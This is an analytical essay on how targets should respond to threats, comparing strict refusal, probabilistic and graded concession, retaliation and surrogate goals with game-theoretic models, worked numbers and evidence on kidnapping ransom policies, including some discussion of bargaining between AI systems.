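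By Wolitzky's formula, if the noise is normally distributed, the two sides agree 70% of the time when its standard deviation is half the pie and 38% of the time when it is the whole pie. (The article describes the first case as a variance of 0.5, which would give about 56%.) The claimant bears the whole loss, since the responder averages zero in both cases, so the claimant would benefit from making its claims easier to see. Announcing a modest claim doesn't help, because a greedy claimant would announce the same thing.

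As in probabilistic concession, larger claims are less likely to succeed. But Wolitzky's responder hasn't committed to a policy, so it can't secure a share for itself. If the error in how the responder sees demands has a standard deviation of half the pie, the same mathematics implies that a responder who could commit to a stricter cutoff would induce the claimant to take only half. Because demands are so hard to see, it would then have to reject 62% of these even splits, leaving each side with an average of 19% of the pie.

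### When both sides see the same evidence

Repeated play can reduce this waste if the claimant also sees the responder's readings. The two can settle on a moderate claim and a cutoff that both know. If the responder rejects a claim, both sides stop cooperating for good with some probability, which discourages the claimant from taking more. They always stop if the responder accepts a claim despite a reading above the cutoff, which discourages leniency.

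Wolitzky shows that the two sides can sustain almost any division with little waste if both are patient enough and very bad readings are strong enough evidence of greed. He compares the cutoff to the trip wires that Schelling considered essential to deterrence.

This fails when only the responder sees the readings. The claimant can't tell whether the responder has let a bad reading pass, so nothing stops the responder from being lenient. The responder then accepts any moderate claim whatever the reading, and the claimant goes back to taking the whole pie. Patient players can still make rejections rare, but the responder gets nothing. Wolitzky proves this for strategies that depend only on the history both players can see and the responder's current reading, and leaves open whether more complicated strategies could do better.

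Firms and governments often hide break-ins by hackers, partly to avoid having to decide how to respond. Wolitzky's results suggest that they could deter more attacks by committing to publish what they find. But in the version of the model where rejecting a claim starts a conflict that nobody can end, the chance that the two sides are still at peace falls towards zero over time in every equilibrium.

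Wolitzky also studies bargaining in which the two sides take turns making offers. In the equilibria he concentrates on, each side does better when its own offers are clear to the other side, and when the other side's offers are unclear to it. A firm with skilled lawyers and a chief executive too busy to read counteroffers would have both advantages. Schelling made a similar point in 1960 about being unavailable for messages, and Alice and Bob might refuse to hear about each other's commitments for the same reason.

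### Who is more likely to give way

Partial concession can be useful even if it doesn't deter every threatener. Against a driver committed to going straight, a target who swerves 97% of the time avoids most crashes, while one who never swerves avoids none. DiGiovanni's criticism applies at least as much to strict refusal, which works only if threateners adjust to it.

Incompatible demands don't have to end in disaster either. A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that two sides who each insist on 51% could punish each other mildly instead of fighting. In the commenter's example, both end up with 47%. Graded concession with a penalty rate of 1/2 gives the same result, but only if both sides are willing to use it.

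Yudkowsky doubts that sensible parties would get into commitment races, because a threatener who expects probabilistic concession gains nothing by committing. DiGiovanni would answer that not every threatener will expect it. One who expects most people to give in may commit before meeting someone who won't.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) discusses reasoners who follow whatever policy looked best before they learned anything. Yudkowsky replied that such a reasoner never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn what the other side has done and still act as it would have chosen beforehand, and that anyone who punishes it for learning should lose by doing so.

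Soto agreed that an agent can learn freely, but said it still has to decide how far to let its actions depend on what it learns. If they depend on the other side's commitments, the agent can avoid some clashes but may become exploitable. If they don't, it is harder to exploit but will have more clashes. The best balance depends on what the agent believes about others, so two careful reasoners with different beliefs may choose policies that collide.

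More intelligence may not solve this problem. Soto notes that as a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not to beat a copy of themselves. Smarter parties can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

Despite the apparent symmetry between targets and threateners, targets may have an advantage. More people will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so a party that has to commit before seeing the other's policy takes less risk by asking for a fair share. DiGiovanni adds that evolution tends to favour a taste for fairness, and targets can also band together against people who make threats. A threatener who is unsure how a target will respond loses nothing by not making the threat, while the target can't choose whether to receive one.

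Other differences favour threateners. If Alice threatens Bob without knowing his policy and he refuses, she loses only $500, while he loses $10,000. She profits on average if people like Bob give in more than a third of the time, and she can pick targets who seem likely to pay. Nobody has shown which set of differences matters more, and the answer may well vary by kind of threat.

### The researchers' view in 2026

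DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he thought others were too confident of this and objected to some of their arguments. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, he still denies that clashing demands are inevitable. He argues that researchers should stop assuming AI systems will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's policy is the best response to the other's actual policy. Each side would need to predict the other's policy accurately to reach one reliably, and each has a reason to commit before it can.

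One objection is that the two sides could learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni answers that their earlier dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and that each will have changed its beliefs about others since then. It is unclear how either should extrapolate from those dealings to an encounter unlike any before it.

He also warns against explaining a party's choices by its wish not to be exploited, rather than by what it expects to happen if it commits. This applies to partial concession too, because if enough threateners commit without seeing the target's policy, the target may lose more by being unexploitable than by giving in. For example, a driver who swerves 97% of the time does worse against someone who will never swerve than a driver who always swerves.

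The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses its agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which make failed bargaining less harmful without changing what either side demands. This approach doesn't rely on everyone agreeing about what is fair. The Center thinks AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by making crude commitments too soon.

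A commenter suggested leaving most of these problems to future AI systems, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni agreed that some can wait. But early systems may face commitment races before they are good at reasoning about them, and their developers may already have made choices that are hard to undo. For example, he would advise against training a system to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards.

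## Comparing expected executed threats under each policy

Most targets face some threateners who would adjust to a known policy and others who have already made up their minds. Conceding more often attracts more of the first group, but a smaller share of threats from either group is carried out. The calculations below are original and use made-up numbers to show how these two effects trade off. They are not forecasts of how many threats a target would face.

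### Counting executed threats

Let T(q) be the number of threats people make when they know that the target concedes with probability q. Let e be the chance that a threatener carries out its threat after a refusal. The expected number of executed threats is

X(q) = T(q)(1 − q)e

Raising q increases T and reduces 1 − q. Differentiating gives

X′(q) = e[T′(q)(1 − q) − T(q)]

where T′ is the rate at which the number of threats grows as q rises. A little more concession lowers X when this expression is negative, which means

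T′/T < 1/(1 − q)

At q = 0 the right-hand side is 1, so the first percentage point of concession reduces executed threats if it attracts less than 1% more threats. At q = 0.5 the next point can attract up to 2% more threats without increasing executed threats. At q = 0.9 it can attract up to 10% more, because going from 90% to 91% eliminates a tenth of the remaining refusals.

If threateners know nothing about the target's policy, T′ is zero and every concession reduces the expected number of executed threats. The condition does not depend on e as long as e stays constant. But if a higher q attracts mainly bluffers, T rises while e falls, so X may not rise.

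### A hundred potential threateners

Suppose 100 people could threaten the target. A share u of them are unresponsive and always make the threat. Each of the others makes it only if q is above their own threshold q*, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A concession rate of 30% therefore attracts 30% of the responsive group. If everyone carries out their threat when refused, e is 1 and

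X(q) = 100(u + (1 − u)q)(1 − q)

| Target concedes | Threats, u = 0.6 | Executed, u = 0.6 | Threats, u = 0.1 | Executed, u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% of the time | 64 | 57.6 | 19 | 17.1 |
| 30% | 72 | 50.4 | 37 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 55 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 96 | 9.6 | 91 | 9.1 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Conceding 30% of the time prevents about ten executed threats when 60% of threateners are unresponsive, but adds about sixteen when only 10% are. A small concession rate helps only if u, the unresponsive share, is above one half, because conceding 1% of the time stops 1% of unresponsive threateners from carrying out their threats but leads 1% of responsive threateners to make one.

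With u at 0.1, the number of executed threats rises until the target concedes about 44% of the time, then falls, returning to 10 when the target concedes about 89% of the time. A target in this position does better by never conceding than by conceding half the time.

The even spread of thresholds favors concession, because extorters often have thresholds below 10%. If the responsive thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum m, the first bit of concession helps only if u is above 1/(1 + m). If m is 10%, more than 91% of threateners would have to be unresponsive. But if no threshold is below 50%, as in a game of chicken where a crash would be terrible, the target can concede almost half the time without attracting additional threats.

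### Who counts as unresponsive

Governments that refuse to negotiate with hostage-takers hope that u is close to zero. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit to this policy. According to Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, that analysis shows that the policy works only under demanding conditions. The terrorists must believe the pledge and gain nothing except through a successful negotiation. Both sides must have all the important information, and the government must spend enough on security to make kidnappings fail.

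A fanatical group that values publicity or martyrdom violates the second of these conditions, and may take hostages even if it fully believes the pledge. The government may also break its pledge when the hostages are important enough. Sandler and Arce mention the Reagan administration, which traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its official policy.

Some threateners would not be deterred by one target's refusal but would be deterred if many targets refused. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist, because carrying out that threat pushes the other nineteen to pay. With Alice's figures, carrying out one threat costs her $500 and helps her collect $19,000 from the other targets, so a single refusal doesn't deter her. If all twenty refuse, she loses $10,000 by carrying out every threat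 and collects nothing. The share u therefore depends partly on what other targets do, and a target acting alone should usually assume that it is higher.

### One shared threshold

The results change if all the responsive threateners have the same threshold and the target knows it. Suppose they all have Alice's payoffs, so q* is one third. If the target concedes slightly less often than that, it receives only the unresponsive threats and refuses about two thirds of them. Compared with strict refusal, this reduces the number of executed threats from 10 to about 6.7 when u is 0.1, and from 60 to about 40 when u is 0.6.

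If the target concedes slightly more than one third of the time, all 100 people threaten it and about 67 threats end in harm. So when u is 0.1, a tiny error in q increases executed threats tenfold.

This cliff also appears in games without threats. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. It proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random, the leader's best commitment almost always takes one of two forms. Either the leader doesn't randomize and the follower has a single best response, or the leader randomizes and the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. A target that concedes with probability exactly q* is in the second case, because the threatener does equally well whether or not it makes the threat.

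Bulinski and colleagues show that if the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range, the best commitment is unlikely to be a randomized one where the follower's other response is only slightly worse for the leader. Strict refusal keeps the target well away from the point where the threatener would switch responses, since a responsive threatener who ignores the refusal loses n + c.

One remedy is to assume that the follower won't always choose its best response. Under the solution concept in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), the follower may choose any response within a small margin of its best, and the leader plans for whichever of these is worst for the leader. If Bob thinks Alice might threaten him even when it costs her up to $100 on average, he can pay slightly less than 27% of the time instead of 33%. With u at 0.1, this raises the number of executed threats from about 6.7 to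 about 7.3, a small increase for the extra safety. If she might accept an average loss of $500, even strict refusal won't reliably deter her.

### Misjudging the threshold

Often the target doesn't know the threshold well enough to choose such a margin. Let m now be the chance that the shared threshold is below the target's concession rate. On average, the number of executed threats is

100(1 − q)(u + (1 − u)m)

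This is lower than under strict refusal only if

m < uq / ((1 − u)(1 − q))

At a concession rate of 30%, if u is 0.1, partial concession leads to fewer expected executed threats than never yielding only when the target's chance of having misjudged the threshold is below 5%. If u is 0.6, that chance can be as high as 64%, because most of the threats would arrive anyway. A target that faces mainly responsive threateners therefore needs to know their payoffs much more accurately.

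In the earlier example of an extorter who gains 10 from a successful threat and loses between 1 and 5 by carrying it out, q* could be anywhere from 9% to 33%. Suppose every cost in that range is equally likely and u is 0.1. A target that assumes the middle cost of 3 will set its concession rate just under 23%. It can then expect 7.7 executed threats if the true threshold is higher than 23% and 77 if it is lower. These two cases are about equally likely, so the average is about 42. Conceding just under 9% of the time, which is below the threshold for every cost in the range, leads to about 9.1 executed threats, only slightly fewer than the 10 under strict refusal.

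Uncertainty about a threshold that all threateners share has the same effect on the average number of executed threats as thresholds that differ between threateners. But a shared threshold is riskier, because either all the responsive threateners are deterred or none are.

The threatener can also change the demand after learning the policy. If Bob pays 30% of the time, a demand for $1,000 is unprofitable for Alice, but if she asks for $2,000, her threshold falls to 20%. Bob therefore has to announce a lower rate for larger demands.

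Threateners may misjudge the target even when the target knows the threshold. In the next table, the responsive threateners all have a threshold of one third. They have seen how Bob responded to 25 earlier threats, and they threaten him if he paid in more than a third of them. Again, 10% of all potential threateners are unresponsive.

| Bob pays | Chance that his record looks too generous | Expected executed threats |
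|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 10 |
| 15% of the time | 0.8% | 9.1 |
| 20% | 4.7% | 11.4 |
| 32% | 41% | 31.6 |

Although 20% is well below the threshold, it is already worse than never paying. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* explains that a longer record doesn't help someone right at the threshold, because the observers' estimate still falls on the wrong side of the threshold about half the time. It does help someone who leaves a margin, which can shrink as the record grows.

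### Adding the cost of conceding

Always yielding produces no executed threats in this model, however many threats it attracts. A target that cared only about minimizing executed threats should therefore always yield. Ranking the policies also requires accounting for what the target gives up.

Becker (1968) made a similar point about crime, proposing that a state minimize a total loss that includes the damage from offences and the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. If deterrence were the only aim, the state could reduce offences almost at will by catching nearly everyone and making the punishment larger than the gain.

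For a target of threats, the corresponding total is

L(q) = T(q)[qd + (1 − q)eh]

where d is the loss from conceding and h is the harm from an executed threat. The next table returns to the thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, with e at 1 and h at $10,000.

| Unresponsive share and cost of conceding | Strict refusal | Concede 30% of the time | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.6, d = $1,000 | $600,000 | $525,600 | $100,000 |
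| u = 0.6, d = $5,000 | $600,000 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| u = 0.1, d = $1,000 | $100,000 | $270,100 | $100,000 |
| u = 0.1, d = $5,000 | $100,000 | $314,500 | $500,000 |

In the second row, conceding 30% of the time still reduces executed threats from 60 to 50.4, but the target loses more money. With these thresholds, a small concession lowers the total loss only if u is above 1/(2 − d/h). This cutoff is about 53% when conceding costs a tenth as much as the harm, and 67% when it costs half as much.

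In the table, always yielding loses less than strict refusal whenever u is above d/(eh), but the table holds the demands and the number of potential threateners fixed. Someone who knows that Bob always pays has no reason to demand only $1,000. If everyone demanded almost $10,000, always yielding would cost him nearly $1 million, more than strict refusal costs for any u below 1. More people would probably threaten him as well.

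Paying also doesn't always prevent the harm. If one threatener in five does the damage anyway, Bob loses $3,000 on average each time he pays $1,000, counting both the payment and the damage.

### Threats that may not be carried out

When some threats are bluffs, the expected harm from refusing is eh instead of h. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a target who doesn't know whether the threatener would lose by following through or gain, perhaps by protecting its reputation. Considering only that encounter, the target should concede if d is less than eh. With a demand of $1,000 and a threatened loss of $10,000, Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real. Below that, he refuses, and some of the threats he refuses are carried out.

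The experiments in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gave language models instructions similar to this rule. One prompt tells a model to give in to severe and credible threats, and to ignore bluffs and threats that would do less harm than meeting the demand. The rule doesn't account for how the target's response affects the number of later threats. That may be harmless in an isolated encounter, but many people interact with a widely used AI system and can learn how it responds.

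### Reduced terms and hardliners

Graded concession fits into the same count. If responsive threateners know that the target's schedule leaves them worse off than making no threat, they stay away, and only the 100u unresponsive threats arrive. If a share a of those threateners accept the reduced terms, the number of executed threats is

X = 100u(1 − a)e

If u is 0.6, e is 1 and half of the threateners will accept a partial concession, 30 threats are carried out under graded concession, compared with 60 under strict refusal. Graded concession can't lead to more executed threats than strict refusal, provided the responsive threateners understand the schedule. The target chooses q, but a depends on how many threateners will settle for less than they demanded.

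Sandler and Arce study a government that faces this problem. Its opponents are a mixture of moderates, who would accept a small concession M, and hardliners, who would rather turn to violence than accept less than H. The government can't tell them apart and has to make everyone the same offer. It does better with the small offer if the share of hardliners is below

(H − M) / (V + B − M)

where V is the damage from violence and B is what a settlement with hardliners is worth to the government, before subtracting the concession. Suppose H is 10, M is 4, V is 5 and B is 11. The limit is then one half. If 30% of the opponents are hardliners, the government should make the small offer, even though it will lead to violence in 30% of cases and the large offer would prevent all of it.

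The small offer also changes whom the government faces, because the moderates settle and only hardliners remain. A larger share of the remaining threats is then likely to be carried out, so e can rise after a concession even if the concession made no one more violent.

### Fewer threats or less harm

A target can also reduce h without changing the number of executed threats. One proposal is to adopt a surrogate goal, where the target starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that threateners threaten that instead. For example, an AI system might be designed to dislike some harmless event as much as it dislikes harm to people. A threatener could then get the same concession by threatening to cause the harmless event, and nobody would be hurt if the threat were carried out.

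If half of the 60 unresponsive threateners switched to threatening the harmless event, a strict refuser would still face 60 executed threats, but the real harm would fall from $600,000 to $300,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges that this doesn't stop the target from losing resources when it gives in, or the threatener from gaining power.

Baumann shows that the method can also weaken the target's bargaining position. Threateners switch to the surrogate only if it is cheaper for them to attack, and a threatener whose attack costs less can demand more. If the two sides split the savings from avoiding the attack evenly, as in Nash's solution, the target pays $100 more in each deal when the surrogate is $200 cheaper to attack.

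The target usually doesn't know these costs, so it has to make the surrogate more attractive to be confident that threateners will choose it. In Baumann's example with normally distributed costs, raising the chance that the surrogate is the lower-cost target from 50% to 92% makes the average bargaining loss about 3.6 times as large. A lower-cost threat also has a lower q*, so a target that adopts a surrogate goal may have to refuse more often. Adopting one is worthwhile if the original harm is catastrophic, but it could increase the number of executed threats.

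### Adding retaliation

In this model, a strict refuser gains nothing by punishing responsive threateners, because they already stay away. But punishment may deter some of those who seem unresponsive. If publishing a victim's files is worth $300 more to an extorter than leaving the victim alone, refusal won't deter it, but retaliation that is certain to cost it more than $300 will, which lowers u.

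Retaliation also raises the thresholds of responsive threateners. Suppose the target punishes only executed threats, and the punishment reduces each threatener's payoff by a quarter of g + c. If thresholds were previously spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest rises from 0 to 20%, so the target can concede up to 20% of the time without attracting any responsive threateners.

With u at 0.1 and Bob's figures, strict refusal without retaliation leads to 10 executed threats and costs him $100,000. If he concedes 20% of the time and punishes every executed threat, 8 threats are executed. He loses $2,000 in concessions and $80,000 in harm. The 8 punishments cost him $1,000 each, which brings the total to $90,000.

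Bob is better off, but he has also carried out 8 punishments. Each was a vow that failed to deter someone and led to harm, though not an executed threat in the usual sense, because the threatener is not the one acting. If punishments count, the total rises from 10 to 16. A policy of punishing every executed threat reduces this combined count only if it prevents more than half of the executed threats.

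There are reasons to treat retaliation and extortion differently. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept retaliation more readily because it can sustain cooperation, which benefits most people, while extortion harms most people. Even so, Baumann considers retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how much of the expected harm from threats comes from each.

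Becker's approach doesn't require deciding whether a punishment is an executed threat, because it includes the harm from punishment in the total loss. A fine adds little to that total, since somebody else receives the money, whereas imprisonment hurts the offender and also costs the public money. By the same reasoning, making Alice compensate Bob adds much less to the total than destroying $2,000 of her money.

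The number of punishments can also be misleading because it leaves out severity. If Bob punished only one in four executed threats, but four times as severely, the number of punishments would fall from 8 to 2 while the average punishment per executed threat stayed the same. Becker cites evidence that offenders usually respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment, so the rarer, harsher punishments might deter fewer people.

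Retaliation can also cause harm when nobody has made a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that using AI agents to make deterrent threats takes humans out of the loop, which could be disastrous if a nuclear submarine's warning system gave a false alarm. Such a threat may be credible only because no human can intervene, so adding a human check could weaken the deterrent. The total loss should include punishments triggered by false alarms, which never appear in X, and any new threats from people the retaliation provokes.

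### Conditions that favour each policy

| Policy | Conditions in its favour | Conditions against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal | Most threateners respond to the policy; their thresholds are low or hard to estimate; conceding is expensive | Many threateners are unresponsive and the harm is severe |
| Probabilistic concession | Many threateners are unresponsive, or the responsive ones have high thresholds that the target knows well; threateners can see the concession rate accurately | Thresholds are close to zero; threateners judge the target by a short record |
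| Graded concession | The demand can be divided; threateners know the schedule, and many unresponsive ones will accept less | Threateners have committed to the full demand or can make up the loss elsewhere |
| Retaliation | Some threateners gain by carrying out their threats; the target can identify them and punish them cheaply | False alarms are common; punishment provokes further harm; unresponsive threateners ignore it |
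| Always yielding | Nearly all threateners are unresponsive; demands are small and stay small | Threateners can raise their demands or come back for more |

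## What kidnappings for ransom show about partial concession

Conceding to threats reduces the number carried out only if it attracts few enough new ones, and nobody can tell from theory alone how many it will attract. Kidnappings provide some evidence, because researchers have estimated how far ransoms and other concessions encourage more of them, and how much more often kidnappers kill hostages whose governments refuse to concede. Insurers have also spent decades learning to pay ransoms without making kidnapping profitable.

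### Selten's model

*Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) describes a kidnapping as a short bargaining game, and *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends that game. In the game, a kidnapper demands a ransom D. The family offers an amount C, which may be less. The kidnapper then either takes the offer and releases the hostage, or kills the hostage and gets nothing.

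Killing the hostage never benefits this kidnapper, so a family facing a perfectly rational one could offer a dollar. Selten therefore assumed that a kidnapper who considers the offer insulting may kill anyway, with probability

a(1 − C/D)

Here, a is the chance that the hostage dies if the family offers nothing. The chance of death falls linearly as the offer rises, reaching zero at the full amount.

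Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies, expressed in money, and k the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its ransom back. Adding a dollar to an offer that is already close to D costs the family (1 + a)(1 − k) on average, because it pays more and is also slightly more likely to have to pay. The same dollar saves it aW/D by making a killing less likely. Paying in full is therefore best as long as

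D ≤ aW / ((1 + a)(1 − k))

Suppose a is 50%, W is $900,000 and k is 25%. The limit is then $400,000.

| Ransom demanded | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | 0% |
| $600,000 | $300,000 | 25% |
| $900,000 | $150,000 | 42% |
| $1,200,000 | Nothing | 50% |

A kidnapper who knows all this demands $400,000 and gets it. Partial payment is dangerous, and it happens only when the kidnapper has asked for too much.

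Above the limit, larger demands bring smaller offers, much as they would under a policy designed to be unexploitable. But the family is only doing what is best for itself in this one case, so the limit is the most it can bear to pay. That may be far more than is needed to make kidnapping worthwhile. If being caught is as bad for the kidnapper as losing $600,000, he still gains $150,000 on average.

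A family would do better if it could commit beforehand to a limit on what it will pay. With these figures, kidnapping is unprofitable if the family caps any ransom at slightly under $200,000. If someone kidnaps a relative anyway and demands $400,000, an offer at that limit leaves a 25% chance of a killing, compared with 50% under strict refusal. However, the kidnapper has to know about the limit before he acts, and most families have never dealt with a kidnapper.

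Better policing raises the ransom in the model. If k rises from 25% to 50%, the ransom rises from $400,000 to $600,000 because the family is more likely to get its money back, though the kidnapper's average profit still falls. Iqbal and colleagues also let the chance of capture depend on what the kidnapper does with the hostage. If the police try harder after a killing, releasing the hostage remains his best choice, but if they try harder after a release, killing the hostage could become more profitable.

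The model also assumes that a killing ends the bargaining, which isn't always true. The Foley Foundation's *Bringing Americans Home 2025* (2025) describes Hamas holding the remains of Omer Neutra, an American-born Israeli soldier, more than a year after he was killed on 7 October 2023.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon, answering a question from reporters, said the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this and, hours later, killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins explains that Nixon's answer became general policy in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). He has studied hostage-taking since the early 1970s, much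 of that time at RAND, an American research organisation.

The strongest statistical evidence for the policy comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), whose work Jenkins summarises. They compared kidnappings of three groups: Americans and Britons, citizens of the other EU countries, and citizens of ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. Eight of those ten countries are in the EU, so the last two groups overlap heavily. They used a Bayesian Poisson change-point model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying monthly rate and estimates when that rate shifted. They then examined how the rate responded to kidnappers' earlier successes in winning concessions.

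Depending on the set of countries, those successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. Brandt and colleagues concluded that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87% increase by refusing to concede.

The countries' records differ less than their reputations suggest. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 10.4% of cases involving Britons, compared with 23.8% for the ten paying countries. In some of the American cases, other governments may have made the concession. Still, a kidnapper who looked only at results would see something like two policies of conceding with some probability, neither close to 0% or 100%.

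Jenkins is much less sure that refusal deters kidnappers. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than of any other Western nationality he compares. Britain, which also refuses concessions, had 149, France 143 and Germany 108. Kidnappings of Americans fell from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the following decade, while concessions were becoming rarer, but kidnappings for cash in Colombia dominated the 1990s figure, and US policy has never stopped families and companies from paying.

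He thinks the most important reason the policy might fail to deter kidnappers is that they are indifferent to it. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and most of them were probably criminals who wanted money from any source. Others wanted publicity, or concessions from a different government.

Kidnappings in Latin America in the 1970s allow a rough comparison between conceding and refusing. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, and within 15 months kidnappers had obtained the release of 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused, but kidnappings continued there too. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to company executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the middle of the decade, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which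 Jenkins attributes mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

Ordinary kidnappings inside the United States fit that explanation. Families routinely pay, often with the FBI's help, yet the crime is rare because kidnappers usually go to prison. This is close to the case where punishment is so certain that targets can pay without making threats profitable. It is also clearer evidence than the studies of military reprisals.

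Jenkins and Brandt's group disagree less than it first appears. Jenkins looked for a fall in kidnappings after the United States began refusing to make concessions, while Brandt's group estimated how many additional kidnappings refusal prevented. Even on the group's highest estimate, 100 of every 187 kidnappings would have happened without the concessions.

### What happens to the hostages

For *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), the Washington think tank New America compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups took hostage between 2001 and 2016.

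| Nationality | Taken hostage | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Among hostages of jihadist groups, 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons went free, compared with 81% of other EU citizens. The contrast is starkest among hostages held by the same group. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria but none of the four Americans. It murdered three of the Americans, and the fourth died in captivity.

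These figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Kidnappers murdered about 15% of American and British hostages combined. If conceding as often as other Western countries cut this to 4% but increased kidnappings by 87%, there would be 187 hostages for every 100 under the present policy, and seven or eight of them would be murdered instead of 15. Conceding would lead to fewer murders, but it would also put 87 more people through captivity and give their kidnappers money for weapons.

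This assumes that policy explains the whole difference in murder rates. If policy explained about two thirds of the difference, the two policies would lead to the same number of murders.

There are good reasons to think that refusing concessions doesn't fully explain how often kidnappers murder American hostages. Britain's policy is just as strict, but kidnappers murder British hostages little more than half as often. A West Point study that Jenkins cites found that jihadist groups killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6%. Jihadists were also fighting the United States and Britain during much of this period, and sometimes killed hostages for revenge or propaganda. France complicates that explanation, because jihadists were hostile to France too but released far more of its citizens.

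Comparing one country before and after a policy change avoids some of these difficulties. In 2010 France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the failed raid that marked the change. But at least five of the 12 were linked to attempted or threatened raids, so they may reflect the danger of rescues more than the refusal to pay. France also kept paying some ransoms, including to Islamic State in 2014.

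### What the data can identify

Comparisons between countries are less reliable because one country's ransom policy can affect another country's hostages. King's College London's *Uncoordinated international ban on terrorist kidnap for ransom demands* (2017) describes terrorists abusing hostages whose governments refuse to pay, to pressure governments that negotiate. Some American hostages may therefore have died partly because Europeans pay. If every country refused, terrorists would no longer have that motive, and comparing countries can't show how many hostages would then survive.

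Rescues can also affect other countries' hostages. In 2014 American forces raided an al-Qaeda site in Yemen to free the journalist Luke Somers. Both he and a South African hostage, Pierre Korkie, were killed. Korkie had been due for release within hours, after a ransom payment of $200,000.

The West Point study found that nationality affects what happens to hostages but not who gets kidnapped. Some gangs seize any foreigner they can and sell the hostage to a terrorist group, so a French ransom could encourage the kidnapping of Americans as much as French people. New America finds no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken, but that is what one would expect if ransoms increased kidnapping for all nationalities. A country with more journalists, aid workers and contractors in Syria will also have more of them kidnapped, whatever its policy.

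Brandt's group tracked kidnappings over time, so its estimates are better suited to finding a general increase. However, kidnappers who gain territory may seize more people and also negotiate from a stronger position, so concessions and kidnappings could rise together even if neither caused the other. Jenkins suggests that al-Qaeda's growth in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans, may explain part of the pattern.

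Both kinds of study also depend on knowing who paid. Governments that officially refuse to pay negotiate in secret, intermediaries disguise deals, and private payments often go undisclosed. Records of kidnappings are incomplete too. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) notes that the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, kidnapped more than 30 times as many people as the Global Terrorism Database records. Some countries have frozen the bank accounts of families who report a kidnapping, or threatened to prosecute those who pay. Such measures could reduce recorded kidnappings without preventing any, which would make refusal look more effective than it is. And if families keep quiet about successful ransoms while murders make the news, the recorded murder rate will be too high.

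Based on these data, concessions probably encourage some kidnappings and refusal probably leads to some hostages' deaths, but neither effect is known accurately enough to calculate the best concession rate.

### How insurers keep ransoms low

Professional negotiators seek a middle course between paying in full and refusing. In *Held to ransom*, Shortland (2019) describes how companies that sell kidnap insurance at Lloyd's of London hire specialists to advise a victim's family or employer. The insurers want hostages back alive, since nobody would buy the insurance otherwise, but also want to avoid large or quick ransoms that would attract more kidnappers.

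The negotiators try to convince the kidnappers that there is little money and that getting it will take time. If possible, a poorer family member or a struggling subsidiary talks to the kidnappers. Employers don't tell staff about their kidnap insurance. When kidnappers threaten violence, the family must never respond by offering more, because that would teach them to threaten again. Circuit Magazine's *Understanding Ransom Demands*, written for the security trade, advises waiting until the kidnappers lower their first demand before making an offer, then raising the offer in ever smaller steps and using odd amounts that suggest the family is scraping money together. It also warns that an insultingly low first offer can provoke violence, which is consistent with Selten's model.

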